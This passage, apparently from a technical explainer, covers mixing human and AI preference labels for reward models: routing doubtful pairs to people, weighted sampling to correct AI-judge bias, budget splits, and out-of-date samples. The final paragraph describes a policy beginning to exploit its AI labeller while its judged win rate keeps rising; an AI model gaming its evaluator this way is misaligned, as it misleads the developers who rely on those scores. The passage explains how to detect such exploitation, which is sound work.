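4. The team trains a new reward model on the human labels, each repeated four times, and on the AI labels with strong support. It leaves out many of the doubtful labels that nobody has checked.
5. The process repeats with the new reward model.

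The team ran this on a quarter of each dataset, then used the final reward model to label the rest. People labelled 6% of HH-RLHF (about 9,700 pairs) and 7% of a set of summaries (about 6,500). The table shows how often policies trained on the resulting labels beat a model trained only to imitate good responses, as judged by Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

| Labels used for training | Conversations (HH-RLHF) | Summaries |
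|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o only | 49.2% | 59.2% |
| GPT-4o, with randomly chosen pairs labelled by people | 52.5% | 59.8% |
| GPT-4o, with doubtful pairs labelled by people | 58.1% | 62.3% |
| People only | 55.7% | 60.2% |

Without human labels, the same procedure left the reward model's accuracy on HH-RLHF at about 75% after five rounds, whereas with them accuracy rose to 88%. The improvement therefore came from the new human judgements, not from the reward model correcting itself.

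However, some of the "human" labels in these tests had been changed. Xu and colleagues trained a reward model on all the original human labels, reversed the ones it contradicted (25% of HH-RLHF and 20% of the summaries), and treated the result as the truth. They had a reason to do this, because policies trained on the altered labels did better (55.7% against 51.0% on HH-RLHF). But the alteration suits a method that looks for labels a reward model contradicts. As the team acknowledges, real annotators would make many of their mistakes on the doubtful pairs that the method sends them.

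The savings also depend on every human label taking the same amount of time. If a doubtful pair takes a person three times as long as an average one, producing 6% of the labels takes 18% of the time needed to produce them all.

### Routing and correction need different samples

Human labels collected only on hard pairs can't simply be reused to correct an AI labeller's win rate. Suppose the AI estimates that a new policy wins 62% of 10,000 comparisons, overstating the win rate by 30 percentage points on the hardest 1,000 pairs and by 3.3 points on the other 9,000. Its average error is about 6 points, so the corrected win rate is 56%. A developer who had people label only the hard pairs would subtract 30 points and get 32%.

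The developer can fix this by choosing pairs at random with unequal but known probabilities. For example, people could label 100 of the 1,000 hard pairs and 100 of the 9,000 others. Each labelled hard pair then counts as 10 pairs and each of the other labelled pairs as 90, and the weighted average error is again 6 points.

Correcting proxy labels with human ones becomes harder if earlier answers determine which pairs people see next. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* notes that most work on prediction-powered inference assumes a fixed sampling plan. The paper develops a method for ranking language models when the choice of which two to compare depends on earlier results.

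### Dividing a budget

For a win rate, the standard-error formula can also be used to split a budget between human and AI labels. If a human label costs $1, an AI label costs one cent and the two disagree on 10% of pairs, the best mix is about 16 AI labels for every human one. A budget of $1,000 then buys roughly 860 human labels and 13,500 AI labels, which together give an estimate as precise as 1,900 human labels alone would. The AI labels take up only about an eighth of the budget, but buying more of them would leave too little money for the shared pairs.

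Some developers have a choice between different kinds of human answer. Dong and colleagues consider the case where two AI models each guess a value, such as a risk score for a post on a website. A person can either say which guess is closer, for a price of 1, or establish the true value, for a higher price, ρ. The AI guesses are free. Dong and colleagues prove that the best plan includes some comparisons if

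$$\rho > \frac{e_1 - e_3}{e_2 - e_3}$$

The ratio divides how much a true value adds to what the AI guesses already reveal about the quantity of interest by how much a comparison adds. If a true value adds five times as much as a comparison, comparisons are worth buying when a true value costs more than five times as much. The rule applies when items are chosen at random. A more elaborate version uses each item's features to decide which answer to buy.

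When true values contain information that comparisons lack, comparisons can never replace them entirely, because the estimate's variance grows without limit as the share of true values approaches zero. This supports measuring the goal directly in at least some cases, however cheap the substitute is.

In Dong and colleagues' study of 5,512 online requests, the method estimated how politeness relates to hedges such as "maybe" more precisely than spending the whole budget on true scores. A request's true score was the average of five people's politeness ratings, and GPT-4o-mini and a DeepSeek model predicted these scores. The study assumed that a true score cost 20, 50, 100 or 200 times as much as a comparison. The comparisons were computed from the true scores, so they contained no mistakes. The method also needed 1,000 fully labelled requests at the start, which did not count towards the budget.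 The study trained no policy, so how to divide a budget for preference training remains largely an open question.

### If people are wrong, or the sample is out of date

All these methods treat a disagreement between a person and an AI as the AI's mistake. In the tax advice example, suppose the AI labeller can look up the deadlines and people can't. The developer then records the human mistakes on the shared pairs as AI bias, and the correction spreads them across all 10,000 labels. The corrected win rate is still an accurate estimate of what people would choose, but it has moved further from the intended goal.

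Careless answers also cause problems. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) explains that training usually assumes each annotator's label is a random draw from the whole population's preferences. It examines how far annotators meet this assumption and how to motivate them to do so. The assumption matters more here than in ordinary training because each of the 200 human labels affects how the developer interprets 50 AI labels. Having several people judge each shared pair, or paying experts to do it, is affordable for 200 pairs but would not have been for all 10,000.

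The human-labelled pairs must also resemble what the policy produces, which changes during training. DB-DPO's weights match the human sample to the responses that the AI labelled before training, so they don't adjust as the policy changes. DIPO recalculates its weights from the current policy, but limits them to the same narrow range. When Xia and colleagues widened the range, which should have made the weights more accurate, win rates fell, probably because a few pairs then counted for too much.

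Weighting cannot make up for responses that are missing from the sample. Suppose optimisation is as strong as choosing the best of 1,000 responses to each prompt. Only about one in 1,000 of the original policy's responses then resembles what users would see. The 200 shared pairs contain 400 responses, so on average they include fewer than one like this. If the AI labeller has a weakness that only such responses exploit, the human sample will probably miss it.

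The developer can draw a new shared sample from the current policy's responses at intervals during training. With 200 pairs and 10% disagreement, each sample measures the AI's average error to within about 4 points, 19 times out of 20. A rise from 6 points to 15 would therefore be clear, and would be a sign that the policy had begun to exploit the labeller, even if its AI-judged win rate was still improving.
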